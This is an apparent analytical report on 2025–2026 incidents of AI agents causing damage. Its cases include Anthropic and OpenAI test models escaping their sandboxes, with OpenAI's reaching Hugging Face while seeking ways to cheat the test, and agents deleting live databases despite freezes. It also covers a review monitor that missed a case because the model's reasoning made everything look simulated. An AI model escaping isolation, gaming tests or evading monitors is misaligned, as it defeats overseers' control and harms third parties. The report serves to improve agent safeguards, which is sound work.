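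Since the incidents, Anthropic has tightened its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also tested its monitors on the cases it had studied in depth. The new monitors that can block actions in real time caught these cases reliably. Another new set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitors to classify everything as simulated. Like OpenAI's reruns of its own incidents, these tests covered only known cases.

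Isolation wouldn't have helped in every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access for a test. When a test needs a live connection, the testers have to limit what the agent can reach and watch what it does.

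### The alert that OpenAI did not act on

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review is more informative about stopping agents, because staff had a warning weeks before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes cybersecurity tests of several models with reduced safeguards, including a highly capable internal research model. The models were supposed to stay within a closed environment, but they exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

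OpenAI teams saw misaligned behaviour by agents in late May but failed to raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, and the breach of Hugging Face followed in July.

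OpenAI's security team discovered the suspicious activity, but by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had independently detected it, stopped it on its own systems, and begun containing the damage.

The models broke through OpenAI's boundary, whereas Anthropic's failed for a different reason. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked in June, but people made the wrong decision about what it found. OpenAI has since restricted network access during tests and isolated risky projects. CyberScoop reports that staff will now get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and that work will pause automatically if a problem is unresolved, in line with OpenAI's pause-by-default rule for its responders.

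### Incidents from autumn 2026

Two more recent incidents were widely covered, but there is less evidence about the agent's role. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge*. According to the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources, an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season in the weeks before its release. The backup had failed too, so the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Nobody has reported what the agent's job on the server was. If the sources are right, the case resembles Replit's, except that the rollback failed here.

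The theft of 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a weaker comparison. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that human attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools, so this was not an agent going wrong by itself. Binance's response did involve permissions, since it withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers and rebuilt systems.

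### Which controls mattered

The table covers the five incidents at Replit, Amazon, PocketOS, Anthropic and OpenAI. "Too late" means the harm was complete before anyone could have stopped the agent or knew they should.

| Incident | Permissions | Separation of test and live systems | Approval | Detection | Stopping | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Too broad | Absent | Freeze ignored | By the user | Too late | Rollback worked after a delay |
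| Amazon, December 2025 (disputed) | Too broad | Unclear | Two-person rule bypassed | Unclear | Unclear | 13 hours, reportedly |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Too broad | Failed | Absent for this command | By the founder, within ten minutes | Too late | Full, after more than 30 hours |
| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | Internet access open by mistake | Failed | Absent | Up to seven months later | Too late | Partial at best, since outsiders' data had leaked |
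| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Network access restricted only afterwards | Failed | Unclear | Alert weeks before the breach | Possible, but staff decided against it | Hugging Face contained the breach |

Permissions or separation failed in every case. These controls work even if the agent misunderstands its task and nobody is watching. If PocketOS's agent had had a staging-only token, the same bad decision would not have disrupted the rental companies' business that Saturday.

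Replit's user had declared a freeze and Amazon had a two-person rule, but these approval rules failed because both agents had permissions that let them act without anyone's consent. The incidents are weak evidence against requiring approval in general. They do support enforcing approval in the system that carries out the action, so that the agent has no way around it. In the refund shop, the payment system should refuse any refund above 200 dollars that lacks an employee's approval, regardless of the credential used.

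A faster stop would not have saved either deleted database. Even an alert within five seconds, the limit in the EU's trading rules, would have left Crane only four seconds to act. The best protection against such an action is to delay it or make it reversible. Stopping matters more when harm builds up over time, as it did at Knight Capital and in the OpenClaw email case. Anthropic's runs went on for many hours and OpenAI had weeks, so a live monitor that could pause the agent could have made a large difference in both cases.

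Several agents were stuck just before they went wrong. PocketOS's agent had hit a credential error, and in three of Anthropic's four cases, the model couldn't reach its intended target or couldn't abandon the exercise. If an agent has no approved way to give up, it may take unauthorized steps to continue. The refund agent should be able to hand any claim to an employee when its five tools aren't enough, and an attempt to use an unfamiliar credential or address should raise an alert.

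In the incidents in the table, permissions and separation were the controls that failed, often because somebody had misconfigured them without knowing it. A company can't assume that its own are sound, so it shouldn't concentrate on them at the expense of its other controls. It also has to test them. The shop's stop drill, for example, uses a test copy of the refund agent that approves every claim. If that copy accidentally held the live payment credential, the drill would pay out real money. Before each drill, someone should confirm that the payment company rejects a live refund from the test copy.

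Permissions also can't prevent an agent from misusing access it needs. PocketOS didn't need its agent to delete live storage, but the refund agent has to pay refunds. Even the narrowest permissions that let it do its job would allow a wrong refund of 50 dollars to the right card. Caps, monitoring and reviewing samples of the agent's work matter more for this kind of error than the incidents suggest.

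### How far the evidence goes

Five incidents are too few to estimate how often any control fails, and the larger collections don't allow such an estimate either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products for companies that use AI agents. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

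Nobody has counted the failures that controls prevented, so published incidents could make an effective control look ineffective. Suppose agents try to delete a live database 1,000 times in a year, and narrow permissions block 990 of the attempts. The other ten succeed and make the news. Every published case would then show a failure of permissions, although permissions had prevented 99 percent of the losses. Approval has the same problem, because a reviewer who rejects a dangerous command has no incident to report. Readers therefore can't use the table to rank the controls by how well they work.

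Most of the accounts also come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers before he published his, and Railway was defending its product to other customers. Amazon sells the agent that the Financial Times blamed. Anthropic has been unusually open and has given METR wide access to investigate independently, but it changed its explanation within two months. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly, and it regretted relying on what Claude said it believed.

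All five incidents involved programming or cybersecurity, where failures tend to be sudden and easy to notice. Less visible failures may go unreported. For example, a shop might not notice that its agent had been wrongly refusing small refunds for months, and would have little reason to publish this if it did.
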